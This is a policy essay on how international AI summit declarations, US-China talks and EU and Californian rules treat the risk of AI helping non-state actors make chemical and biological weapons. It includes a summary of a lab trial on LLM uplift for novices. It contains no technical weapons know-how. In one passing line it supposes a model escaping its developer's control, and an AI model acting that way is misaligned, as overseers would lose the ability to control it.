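The Paris statement uses the word "safety" four times but never specifies what people need to be safe from. One use is in the name of the Bletchley summit and another is in the phrase "Trust and Safety". The other two appear where the signatories credit the earlier summits with progress on AI safety and where they call for a "global reflection" on safety alongside gender equality, linguistic diversity and consumer protection.

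The word "risks" occurs once in the Paris statement, where the signatories promise to "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity". Information integrity means, roughly, that people can rely on what they read and see, so the main risks to it are disinformation and faked images. When the UK announced the Bletchley Declaration, it listed cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation as areas of risk, and only disinformation remains in the Paris statement. In *Seven recommendations for Paris AI Declaration to turn into action*, Reporters Without Borders welcomed the mention of information integrity but complained that the signatories had not committed to concrete measures. The phrase does not cover weapons, because a chatbot that gives a terrorist a correct recipe for a nerve agent creates a danger without making any information less reliable.

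### Indirect references

Several passages have some connection with weapons, though all of them are weak.

In paragraph 5, the signatories "commend the role" of the Bletchley and Seoul summits without reaffirming the texts those summits produced. Governments normally "reaffirm" an earlier commitment when they want to repeat it. The signatories used that verb one paragraph earlier for their commitment to start a UN dialogue and a UN scientific panel on AI, and they could have done the same for the Seoul statement.

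In the same sentence, the signatories "note the voluntary commitments launched there". In diplomatic language, to "note" something is to acknowledge it without approving it. The commitments are probably those that AI companies made in Seoul, though the phrase might also include the ministers' plan to prepare proposals on thresholds for severe risk in time for the Paris summit. The signatories do not mention thresholds or explain what happened to that plan.

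Paragraph 3 refers to weapons of mass destruction more indirectly. It acknowledges a long list of existing work on AI, including the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced the G7 code of conduct that covers all four kinds of these weapons. Readers have to know the code to see the link, and by acknowledging the process, the signatories accepted only that it exists.

The reference to international humanitarian law is closer to the subject, because this law of armed conflict includes the ban on using chemical and biological weapons in war. The signatories want a global reflection on AI to include "respect of international laws including humanitarian law and human rights law". The ministers in Seoul had paired human rights law with the two weapons conventions and Resolution 1540. In Paris, humanitarian law replaced the conventions and the resolution. It is a poor substitute in the cases that worried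 the ministers, because it governs the conduct of war and does little to stop a small group preparing an attack in a country at peace, where criminal law and export controls matter much more.

### Why the limit to civil uses doesn't explain the silence

A footnote limits the Paris statement to "civil applications and use of AI only". At first sight, this could explain why the statement leaves out weapons, since people tend to think of them as a military matter.

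But texts of this kind usually contrast "civil" with "military", meaning AI that armed forces use or that governments develop for them. Suppose a graduate student asks a commercial chatbot how to make a toxin more potent. The chatbot is a civil product, the student belongs to no army, and stopping him would probably be a job for the police. The footnote does not obviously exclude this case.

Making a poison probably counts as a "civil" use under the footnote. Otherwise the footnote would also exclude fraud and other crimes committed with ordinary software, which is hard to believe of a text meant to cover trust in AI.

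The signatories also wrote that the limit was "in line with the approach of previous Summits". In Seoul, ministers had named chemical and biological weapons and mentioned only non-state actors as the people whom AI might help. If the Paris signatories were following the same approach, they could have copied that sentence without exceeding the limit. The footnote suggests that the text did not cover states' own weapons programmes, but the ministers in Seoul had already left those out.

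### What the drafts show

The fullest early version is a draft dated 30 January 2025, which the AI policy newsletter Transformer published before the summit. According to Transformer's *Leaked*, multiple sources supplied it. The draft gives the number of countries as "XX" but otherwise matches the published statement almost word for word, including the passage on information integrity. It contains nothing about weapons or severe risks.

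Another version, which the Council of the European Union sent to the member states on 7 February, has the same gaps. The table compares these two versions with the published text and with an undated earlier draft, from which the news service MLex quoted one sentence.

| Subject | Early draft, as quoted | 30 January, leaked | 7 February, EU version | 11 February, published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons or severe risks | None in the quoted sentence | None | None | None |
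| Earlier voluntary commitments | "a clear monitoring of the progress achieved" | "we note" | "we note" | "we note" |
| Other forums on AI governance | Not quoted | "take notes of efforts and discussions" | "worked towards a mapping" | "take notes of efforts and discussions" |
| Limit to civil uses | Not quoted | Not in the leaked copy | Yes | Yes |

Transformer's copy has no footnotes, so the limit to civil uses may have been lost in copying. If the drafters instead added the limit after 30 January, it cannot be the reason they left out weapons, because the text already omitted them by that date.

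The sentence about other forums was weakened between 7 and 11 February, but the weaker wording was already in the January draft. Either someone added the mention of the mapping and someone else removed it, or two versions were circulating at once. The Council of the European Union recorded that the version it received on 4 February reflected comments from the member states, so one of them may have asked for the mapping to be mentioned.

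The map did exist, and Singh and Verdier described it in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, on behalf of the working group they had chaired for India and France. The group met for seven months and brought together 29 states, 6 international organisations, 7 technology companies and 10 civil society organisations. It also compiled a review of governance initiatives, based on what the organisations running them had declared. The rapporteurs decided not to publish the review because they had neither the capacity nor the legitimacy to verify those declarations. That may be why the mapping disappeared from the statement, since governments would have been publicising work that the public could not see. Whatever the reason, the dispute was about forums and had no visible connection with weapons.

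The change that matters more for safety came earlier. Hersey (2025), in *Paris, where the world left AI safety and regulation concerns behind*, reported that the early draft committed participants to monitor progress on the voluntary commitments from Bletchley and Seoul. By 30 January, the draft only had participants "note" those commitments. Hersey also reported that a reference to the work of the network of AI safety institutes had gone. This is good evidence that the drafters weakened the text on safety, although nobody has reported who asked for the changes. The monitoring commitment might have helped keep pressure on companies to test for dangerous capabilities, but the part that Hersey quoted does not mention weapons.

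Other evidence from early drafts concerns different subjects. In a second article, *Expectations for Paris AI summit agreement further reduced, draft documents show*, Hersey (2025) wrote on 4 February that the organisers had scaled back their ambitions on human rights, job protection, the environment and global governance. The UN had become more prominent in the drafts and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development less so.

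The French presidency also seems to have quoted an old draft by mistake. The Élysée's *Pledge for a Trustworthy AI in the World of Work* (2025), which companies were invited to sign, quotes the summit's declaration as promising "to protect human rights, fundamental freedoms and the environment and to promote social justice". The adopted statement doesn't contain those words, evidently because someone cut them from the draft.

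These fragments show that the text shrank a good deal in January, as governments or hosts cut material on monitoring, labour rights, social justice and the environment. If an early draft had contained a sentence on chemical and biological weapons, journalists looking for signs of retreat on safety would have had good reason to report its removal. The lack of any such report is decent evidence that there was no such sentence, but the drafts that the European Commission showed member states on 14 and 21 January could still contain one.

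### How the EU approved the text

The EU's approval was quick and, as far as the record shows, nobody raised weapons. The Commission announced on 19 November 2024 that it intended to take part, and on 2 December the Council authorised it to negotiate. Austria's parliamentary register shows that Austria sent written comments on 31 January, but it lists only their title.

The written vote on the final version opened on 5 February. The Council of the European Union extended it twice, and it closed on the evening of 6 February with every delegation in favour. Governments could attach a statement to their vote. The Council published one, from Italy, which reserved the right to decide later whether to join a planned platform for public-interest AI because it had too few details about the platform. Italy had signed the ministers' text in Seoul, but it recorded no objection to the omission of weapons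 of mass destruction. No other member state recorded an objection of any kind.

The extensions suggest that some capital needed more time, perhaps Rome. It would be a stretch to read a dispute over security into them.

### The hosts' agenda

France had decided what kind of summit it wanted well before anyone saw a draft. Its November 2024 note to other EU governments, published as the Council of the European Union's *AI Action Summit* (2024), began with the "huge" opportunities AI offered for growth, social development and access to health, food, energy and education. The summit's five topics followed from this, and "trust in AI" was the only one under which a sentence on weapons would naturally have fitted. CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit* interpreted the change in the event's name, from "safety" to "action", as a shift towards adopting AI.

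The statement's priorities closely match that agenda. They concern access to AI, open and ethical systems, competition, jobs, sustainability and international cooperation. The signatories wrote that they had discussed AI and energy at a summit "for the first time" and welcomed an observatory to measure AI's energy use.

Transformer reported that Anne Bouverot, President Macron's special envoy in charge of the summit, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction" and said there was "no evidence" for them. The programme seems to have reflected her view. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, describes presentations on emerging security threats held in hotels around Paris, while the organisers put discussion of the new International AI Safety Report in a back room.

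An organiser with these views is unlikely to have begun a draft with biological weapons. This is the best explanation for the omission because it doesn't require a negotiation that nobody has reported. It is still an inference, and it doesn't explain why the statement omits weapons when France and its co-chair, India, had both signed the sentence about them in Seoul. The statement covers linguistic diversity and intellectual property, so the drafters could also have included half a sentence on weapons.

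The hosts may have left out a warning that AI might help terrorists make weapons because they wanted to promote open AI models, which anyone can download and adapt. A developer cannot easily keep safeguards on such a model after releasing it, so the warning would have given critics of open models an argument in a text meant to encourage those models. Nobody involved has given this as a reason.

### A longer list of signatories

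More governments had to agree on the Paris statement than on either of the earlier texts, and China was again among them. Jessica Galissaire, an expert, told Euronews (2025) after the summit that drafting with so many countries often leads to "a very weak statement, or even platitudes", because the drafters look for the smallest common denominator.

That is probably true of the statement as a whole. For weapons, the lists of names make it less convincing. On the first Paris list, 21 of the 57 states had signed the ministers' statement in Seoul. Another 22 belong to the EU, which had signed it on their behalf. Only 14 were new to the weapons wording in both respects:

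- Brazil and China, which had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration
- Armenia, Kazakhstan, Monaco, Norway, Serbia and the Vatican
- Djibouti, Morocco, Senegal and South Africa
- Thailand and Uruguay

All of these except the Vatican, which is not a UN member, were already bound by Resolution 1540 to keep chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors. Norway and Uruguay seem very unlikely to have refused to repeat that concern. China might have refused, for the reasons that could have kept it out of the Seoul statement, but no journalist or official has reported a Chinese objection to weapons wording in Paris. Since most of the signatories had accepted such wording the previous May, the hosts could have proposed the same sentence to the other 14.

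The hosts may not have wanted to try to include a sentence on weapons of mass destruction. They hoped for as many signatures as possible, according to Axios' *Paris AI summit forecast* (2025), so they had little reason to add a sentence that might lose them China's signature. They could have left it out because they feared an objection, even if nobody raised one. This explanation also fits with the hosts' own lack of interest in the subject.

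Six countries that signed in Seoul are missing from the first list of Paris signatories: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the UK and the United States. Later counts are higher, so one or more of the first four may have joined afterwards. The UK and the United States, which had done the most to put AI and weapons on the agenda in 2023, did not sign, but both had a chance to influence the drafts.

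### American objections

Pineau and colleagues reported that the United States gave no immediate reason for its refusal, and Law Gazette wrote that it declined to set any out. The closest thing to a first-hand explanation is Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit, which The Spectator's *Read* reproduces in full. Vance said he had come to talk about opportunity, not AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. He also warned against excessive regulation and insisted that AI must stay free of "ideological bias".

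None of this is a complaint that the statement leaves out weapons. *The Paris AI Summit*, from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, suggested that some people might see ideological bias in the statement's call for inclusive AI that follows international frameworks. If the Americans objected to that wording, adding a sentence on biological weapons would not have won them over.

The United States may have had a sentence on severe risks removed before refusing to sign anyway. According to RUSI, The Times reported that the United States wanted no reference to existential risk, the environment or the UN. The signatories mentioned the UN several times and gave the environment a prominent place, so the hosts did not give way on those two points. Existential risk is missing, as the United States reportedly wished, but it was already missing on 30 January, ten days after Donald Trump took office.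 The draft of 14 January predates his inauguration. If severe risks appear in that draft but not in the next ones, American pressure would become a much better explanation. If they don't appear in it, the new administration had nothing of this kind to remove.

Existential risk is also a different subject from the one the ministers had raised in Seoul. It means a threat to humanity's survival, such as losing control of a superintelligent system. A chemical attack by a small group would be terrible, but it wouldn't come close to that. An American objection to existential risk as a subject wouldn't automatically extend to the risk from weapons, which is an old concern of American security policy and had appeared in President Biden's executive order. Trump had just rescinded that order, but not necessarily because of its passage on weapons.

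### The British refusal

The UK gave national security as one of its reasons for not signing. On the day of the summit, a government spokesperson told the BBC that the UK agreed with much of the declaration but felt it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security and the challenge AI poses to it". BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* also quoted Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research institute on AI and society, who found it hard to pinpoint what in the text the government disagreed with.

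Ministers repeated this wording for months. Lord Vallance, a science minister, used it in a written answer on 26 February (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Twycross (2025), another minister, used it in a July letter to Lord Effingham and added that security "remains a vital part of AI's future". The government did not mention chemical or biological weapons in any of these statements, or say what the harder questions were.

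National security includes attacks on computer networks, espionage, sabotage of power stations and the use of AI by hostile armies, as well as weapons in the hands of terrorists. The UK signed a separate agreement on cybersecurity in Paris, where it could address that concern, so it is a little more likely that the missing subject was something else.

The British government's other actions make it plausible that it had weapons in mind when it complained about national security. It had warned about AI and bioweapons before Bletchley and had put chemical and biological weapons at the top of its press release from Seoul. On 14 February, three days after refusing to sign in Paris, it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and listed the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons among the risks the institute would study. But the earlier statements came from the previous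 government, which left office in July 2024, and even the February announcement shows only that weapons were one of several concerns.

Feryal Clark, the minister responsible for AI, told Parliament on 7 March that the UK had "worked hard to agree text" that balanced opportunity with security, but could not reach agreement on all parts of the declaration. Her answer, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, is direct evidence of bargaining. The UK had asked for something, so France or others must have turned it down or offered too little. Clark did not give the disputed wording.

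In the House of Lords on 29 April, Baroness Kramer asked which words the government had wanted to remove from the declaration. Vallance replied that he was happy to write to her with "the precise details", according to Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Debates between Lord Vallance of Balham and Baroness Kramer* (2025). Her question assumed that the UK had wanted a shorter text, but the government had mostly complained about what the text lacked. If the UK proposed a passage on national security and the other governments refused it, the details Vallance offered would be the best place to find it. They might show that governments did bargain over weapons in Paris, and that the UK tried and failed to have them included.

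Another explanation, which MLex reported as speculation, is that the UK mainly wanted to side with the United States. Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the UK's AI Safety Institute, had told Transformer before the summit that if the new American administration did not sign, the UK "should strongly consider also declining". LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025) reported that the prime minister's office denied following Washington. If the UK did want to side with the Americans, national security could have given it a respectable public reason. The vagueness of the official statements is consistent with this explanation, but also with governments' normal reluctance to reveal what they asked for in private talks.

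### The critics and the French reply

The leaked draft had annoyed specialists in AI safety before the summit opened. Bradley complained that it contained nothing concrete on technical research or government testing of AI systems. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, called it "a wasted opportunity" to build on Bletchley and Seoul. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, objected that the draft did not mention the threat AI might pose to humanity, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *World leaders seek elusive AI common ground at Paris summit*. The Ada Lovelace Institute criticised the absence of the earlier summits' safety commitments, according to UKTN's *Paris AI summit declaration ‘not strong enough’ says Lovelace Institute* (2025).

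Nick Moës of The Future Society, a policy organisation that took part in a consultation before the summit, welcomed the energy observatory and called the public-interest platform "promising". But he wanted stronger international efforts against systemic risks.

These critics compared Paris with Bletchley and Seoul, but most did not mention that the words "chemical or biological weapons" had been dropped. They were thinking mainly about superintelligence, or about testing in general. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, was an exception. In a statement on the summit, he said that international meetings should address AI's security risks more fully, and gave the example of non-state actors misusing AI to make such weapons.

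The French government did not respond when Transformer asked it about the draft. According to the Council of the European Union's *AI and follow-up of the AI Action Summit* (2025), the government told other EU governments in May 2025 that the summit had been "a diplomatic success, but also an economic one", and drew attention to the investment announced there.

Singh and Verdier offered a more considered defence of the hosts' approach. They argued that governance includes shared infrastructure, open standards and skills as well as texts and commitments, and that governments should agree on what needs governing before they design a system for it. They also warned of a "race to the bottom" in which countries lose sight of safety, and included security and military use in their list of issues. But they wrote this as co-chairs of a working group, and the governments that signed the statement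 did not adopt it.

Some outsiders thought the hosts were right to change the subject. A commentary published by eTrade for all, a partnership on digital trade, welcomed "the end of Bletchley's AI risk focus" and credited the summit with clarifying the debate. On this view, the earlier summits had spent too much time on speculative dangers, and governments in poorer countries had more pressing concerns, such as getting any access to AI.

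That is a reasonable answer to Tegmark, or at least one he would have to argue with. It works less well for chemical weapons. In 1995 the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve agent it had made, on the Tokyo underground, killing more than a dozen people. People may disagree about how much AI would help another such group, but the group itself would not be "science fiction", to use Bouverot's phrase.

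## Did the wording bind anyone, and what have later texts said?

The ministers in Seoul set a deadline for only one of their promises on severe risk, which was to develop proposals on thresholds in time for the next summit, in France. No joint proposal is publicly known, and the 2026 summit declaration contains even less about danger than the Paris statement. The rules that name chemical and biological weapons and require action come from the European Union and California.

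### The missing proposals

The UK government wrote in its press release from Seoul that the proposals would be ready "for discussion ahead of the AI Action Summit". According to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Declaration on Commitments to Address Severe AI Risks* (2024), an entry in a database of digital regulation, governments would discuss them at the summit itself. Either way, the deadline passed in February 2025.

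The database's timeline lists only one event, the adoption of the ministers' statement on 22 May 2024. This is weak evidence that nothing followed, since the staff of such a database may not keep checking on a political promise. The Paris statement is better evidence because it doesn't mention thresholds, even where the signatories praised the earlier summits and had an obvious place to welcome any proposals.

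Some related work went ahead. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development ran a public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI in the summer of 2024. That November, the international network of AI safety institutes met for the first time, in San Francisco, and issued a joint statement on assessing the risks of advanced systems. The institutes wanted assessments to be transparent and reproducible, among other things, but they did not say how much help with a weapon would make a model's risk severe. Meanwhile, the companies that had made commitments in Seoul were writing their own thresholds.

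The ministers expressed only "the ambition of developing proposals", so it is hard to accuse any of them of breaking a promise. A government could claim to have pursued that ambition after one meeting with a few companies.

### The New Delhi declaration

India hosted the fourth summit in February 2026. The AI Impact Summit (2026) issued the full declaration with a list of endorsers, and the four questions used for the earlier texts are easy to apply to it.

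It names no weapon and no dangerous field of science. The section on science covers only the benefits of AI for research and does not mention biology or chemistry. It describes no harmful act by a state, a non-state actor or an AI system. It presents AI throughout as something that people need more of, and the governments want to remove "structural barriers" to research infrastructure. In 2023, the G7 leaders had worried that AI would make it easier for people to make weapons.

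The governments mostly undertake to "take note" of platforms, principles and playbooks. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times in a short text. The words "risk", "harm", "safety" and "misuse" do not appear. The Paris signatories had at least promised to address risks to information integrity.

The New Delhi declaration comes closest to mentioning weapons of mass destruction when it says that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important", but it does not specify those aspects. The same sentence also recognises "the importance of security in AI systems", which most naturally means protecting those systems against attack. "Security aspects" could include biological weapons, but the phrase is broad enough to include stolen passwords too. The declaration is therefore on the first step of the scale of explicitness, silence.

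A draft shows that nobody removed a reference to weapons in the last days before the summit. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) contains the version EU delegations received on 10 February, nine days before the declaration's date. It matches the final text apart from small corrections of grammar and spelling and a blank where the number of countries would go. The word "revised" appears on its cover page, so there was at least one earlier version, which could have been different. The paper went to the Council's working party on telecommunications and, as with the earlier summits, carries no code for disarmament.

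Fortune (2026) reported that the declaration was widely expected on a Friday but came out late on the Saturday. The wording had hardly changed in eleven days, so the organisers may have spent the extra day collecting endorsements, or refusing amendments, which would not appear in the text.

### Who endorsed it

The summit's list contains 89 names, made up of 87 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. According to *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency IANS, 88 countries and organisations had endorsed the text by 21 February, and Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala brought the total to 91. The summit's list includes Bangladesh but not the other two, which joined soon afterwards.

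Of the 27 countries whose ministers named chemical and biological weapons in Seoul, all but Nigeria and Türkiye are on the New Delhi list. The list also includes Russia, Iran, and two countries that accepted the word "biotechnology" at Bletchley but did not sign in Seoul, China and Brazil.

The United States and the UK both refused to sign in Paris but endorsed the New Delhi declaration. It is hard to see how the New Delhi text addresses the "harder questions around national security" that the UK had found lacking in the Paris text, unless the phrase about security aspects was enough. By 2026, at least, the British government evidently did not require a summit declaration to mention weapons before signing it.

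### The US and Chinese statements of September 2026

The United States and China, the two countries that matter most for advanced AI, began a separate conversation in 2026. During President Trump's visit to China in May, he and President Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to People's Daily Online's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, set it up. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, which cites China's commerce ministry, describes them as the lead negotiators on trade and treats the AI agreement as one result of trade talks held from 20 to 23 September. So here too, people who do not normally work on weapons control were in charge of the subject.

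Each government published its own account after the two presidents met in Washington. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both:

| | White House, 25 September | Chinese State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
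| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Other result | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence." Apart from that term, the two accounts differ very little, and both belong on the first step of the scale. Their answers to the first three questions are the same. Neither passage names a weapon or a scientific field, says whose acts the governments fear, or describes what AI might contribute to an attack.

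On the fourth question, this agreement does a little better than New Delhi's, because the governments agreed to set up a channel and an observer can check whether they have done so. But they did not define an "incident". A model that escaped its developer's control would surely be one. If police arrested a man who had used a chatbot to plan a toxin attack, the two governments might disagree about whether the case was an AI incident, an ordinary crime or a matter for the intelligence services.

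Negotiators in Washington did address weapons in a passage unrelated to AI. In the same White House fact sheet, the leaders agreed that Iran can never have a nuclear weapon, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reported.

### What Bessent said about biological weapons

Some reports of the talks do mention biological weapons. On 21 September, the day after a twelve-hour session with He, Bessent told journalists about the next step. Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit*, which carried a report by Turkey's Anadolu Agency, paraphrased him as wanting protocols for threats that included "cyber and biological weapons proliferation by non-state actors", a phrase close to the Seoul wording.

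The direct quotation in *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months* differs from the paraphrase. Bessent told CNBC that the two sides should agree on the leading dangers, "whether it's uncontrollable agents, whether it's non-state actors, and cyber non-state actors". He named the actors and one method, hacking, but not biology, though he may have mentioned biological weapons at another point. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* repeated the paraphrase a week later, also without quoting him.

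Biological weapons are a reported topic for the dialogue, but the published agreement doesn't document them, and at most an American official wanted to discuss them. China's foreign ministry told the same Turkish news agency that it was ready to continue the exchanges and wanted the UN to have a central role in governing AI. This fits the earlier guess that Beijing might accept language on weapons more readily in a UN body than in a text drafted elsewhere.

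The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US organisation that works on nuclear and biological dangers, wanted the two presidents to go further. Its *Trump-Xi Summit*, published on 24 September, described a "leadership vacuum" on AI and bioweapons and urged them to start filling it at once.

### The November meetings

By the time Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the two governments had made some plans for the dialogue but had published no further text on weapons. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent had told an audience in New York he expected the sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Seoul ministers had this kind of work in mind, and it could include testing whether models help with weapons. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi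 meeting* (2026) cited Reuters reports that some of the planned talks would deal with misuse but the emergency channel was not yet working.

In Shenzhen, Xi called for China and the United States to guard against AI's "safety risks" and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump announced the next day that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report, said nobody had explained what the guardrails would look like or when the governments would negotiate them.

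Bessent gave only one detail, saying the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Unlike the Seoul sentence, this agreement covers states' use of AI in their own armed forces, and it wouldn't affect a small group asking a chatbot about nerve agents.

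Two other texts from that month had different sets of signatories. The United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, on the security of AI supply chains. All of them except Qatar had signed the ministers' statement in Seoul, and China had no say in the wording. They promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive technology, which they defined as including software and knowledge as well as goods. VOA described the aim as protecting the technology and those who invest in it, and did not mention weapons of mass destruction. Like the leaders in Seoul, this like-minded group had other priorities.

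The 21 members of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation, including the United States and China, adopted a declaration in Shenzhen that also covers AI. City News Service's summary, *APEC Leaders Adopt Shenzhen Outlook on Trade Digitalization, Supply Chains, AI* (2026), mentions biotechnology as a way to modernise farming. The Bletchley declaration used the same word in a sentence about danger.

### Laws that name the weapons

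The EU's AI Act is binding law, and it treats the most capable general-purpose models as a source of "systemic risk". Article 55 requires their providers to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level". The article doesn't mention weapons, but recital 110 does. Recitals are part of the Act's preamble, which helps courts interpret the law but creates no duties.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, links this duty to weapons of mass destruction. Independent experts drafted it for the European Commission, and a company may sign it to show that it complies with the Act. One of the four risks that every signatory must assess for such models is the risk of enabling chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear "attacks or accidents", including by "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors". The company must decide in advance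 what level of risk it will accept and may not go ahead with a model that exceeds it.

A company that refuses to sign the code, as Meta did, is still bound by the Act if it sells such a model in the EU, and must show in some other way that it has dealt with systemic risks. The Commission can fine a provider that breaks these rules up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

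California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The first kind listed is a model providing "expert-level assistance in the creation or release of" a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

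Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing such risks. It must cover the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general can seek up to a million dollars for each violation.

| | Seoul statement, 2024 | New Delhi declaration, 2026 | EU code, 2025 | California law, in force 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Chemical and biological | None | All four kinds | All four kinds |
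| Whose act | Non-state actors | None | "Malicious actors", and accidents | Anyone |
| AI's part | To "meaningfully assist" | None | To lower barriers or increase the impact | "Expert-level assistance" |
| Who must act | Governments, which plan to prepare proposals | Nobody | Companies that sign | Large developers |
| Step on the scale | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

Both sets of rules are broader than the Seoul sentence. They include nuclear and radiological weapons, and neither excludes hostile governments. The EU code also covers accidents.

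California's law also specifies what to compare a model's help with, which the ministers had left open. It excludes information that a person could get in substantially similar form from a public source other than an AI model.

Neither set of rules fixes a common threshold, however. European and Californian officials require developers to set their own thresholds and then hold them to those. Two companies can still disagree about how much help with a pathogen is too much, a question the Seoul ministers' proposals might have settled.

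### Can models meaningfully assist non-state actors in 2026?

The Seoul ministers described the capability as "potential". Whether any model now has it depends on what counts as meaningful help and who receives that help.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a set of internal rules, contains a test very like the ministers' phrase. A model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry if it can give "meaningful counterfactual assistance", meaning help they would not otherwise have had, to novices trying to create a known threat. OpenAI first applied this level in July 2025, to ChatGPT Agent. It called this a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI again treated a model as High in biology in the system card, or safety test report, that it published with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026.

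Anthropic similarly added stricter safeguards in May 2025 because it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with a basic technical education to make such weapons. It released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 under the same level of protection.

These classifications are serious evidence, because they cost the companies money and annoy some customers. But a developer may apply one because it cannot rule out a dangerous capability, even if it has not observed one. Most of the underlying tests measure a model's answers to questions, or the quality of plans that people write with its help. A good plan may still fail in the lab because cells die and samples get contaminated for reasons no manual mentions.

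Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this part in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and large language models. From June to August 2025, the participants attempted five tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus from genetic material. The researchers registered their analysis in advance, and the people assessing the results did not know who had used a model.

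The models made no significant difference to the main result. Four participants with a language model (5.2 per cent) completed the workflow, compared with five (6.6 per cent) without one. The group with models did better on four of the five tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the other group, but even that fell just short of statistical significance.

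When the researchers pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so a model could have slightly hindered novices or more than doubled their chances. Only nine people finished the workflow, so the trial could not have detected a modest effect on completion.

People who doubt the danger can reasonably cite this trial as the best experiment available. Many had expected a large effect because of a benchmark score, but the trial did not find one. However, it used models from mid-2025, and developers have released more capable ones since. It also tested only novices, and only in biology, while the Seoul ministers put chemical weapons first and used wording that covers trained scientists too.

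Help with only part of a weapons project also counts under the Seoul sentence. Hong and colleagues found signs that participants with models got further through the intermediate steps, though their statistical analysis left some doubt on every task. If getting further counts as meaningful assistance, the condition may already have been met in 2025. A stricter reading would require the assistance to make the difference between failure and a working weapon, which no published trial has shown for novices.

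A government would find either reading awkward to apply without an agreed threshold, because the same 1.4-fold estimate can support opposite decisions.

### Do declarations like these change anything?

The case for declarations is that they put a subject on the agenda and give later drafters words that governments have already accepted. The EU's AI Act is unusually direct evidence of this. Recital 110 says that "international approaches" have identified a need to watch for certain risks, and the first it lists is "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which is almost identical to wording in the Bletchley Declaration. The recital next lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and, like the G7 code of conduct, refers to lowering "barriers to entry". EU negotiators reached a political deal on the Act in December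 2023, weeks after both texts appeared.

Non-binding language can enter a law within months. The drafters took the list of weapons from the G7 code and only general terms from Bletchley, which did not name the weapons. If the G7 had written "biotechnology" instead, the drafters might have needed another source. This suggests that a declaration's wording matters more than its number of signatories, since the G7 code had far fewer than Bletchley.

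The Seoul sentence has had no comparable success. EU ministers gave the AI Act its final approval on 21 May 2024, a day before the Seoul statement, so the Act could not have borrowed from it. The terms "malicious actors" and "barriers to entry" in the EU code are closer to the G7 text. Bessent used the term "non-state actors", but it was standard long before the Seoul summit.

The Seoul summit may have had more influence through the companies. Sixteen of them promised there to publish their thresholds, and the EU code and the California law now oblige developers to do something similar. Lawmakers find it easier to require what the largest firms already do. But the governments only "noted" the document containing these promises, and it would probably have had the same influence if the ministers had never mentioned weapons.

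The opposing view is that a declaration changes nothing unless it imposes a duty. The threshold promise supports this, since the deadline passed with no proposal and no consequence. The New Delhi declaration is stronger evidence, because it shows that agreed language saves drafters time but doesn't give a host a reason to raise the subject. Ministers from twenty-five countries had approved language on chemical and biological weapons less than two years earlier. Those countries were unable to get it into the declaration, or perhaps didn't want to, and all of them endorsed the text without it.

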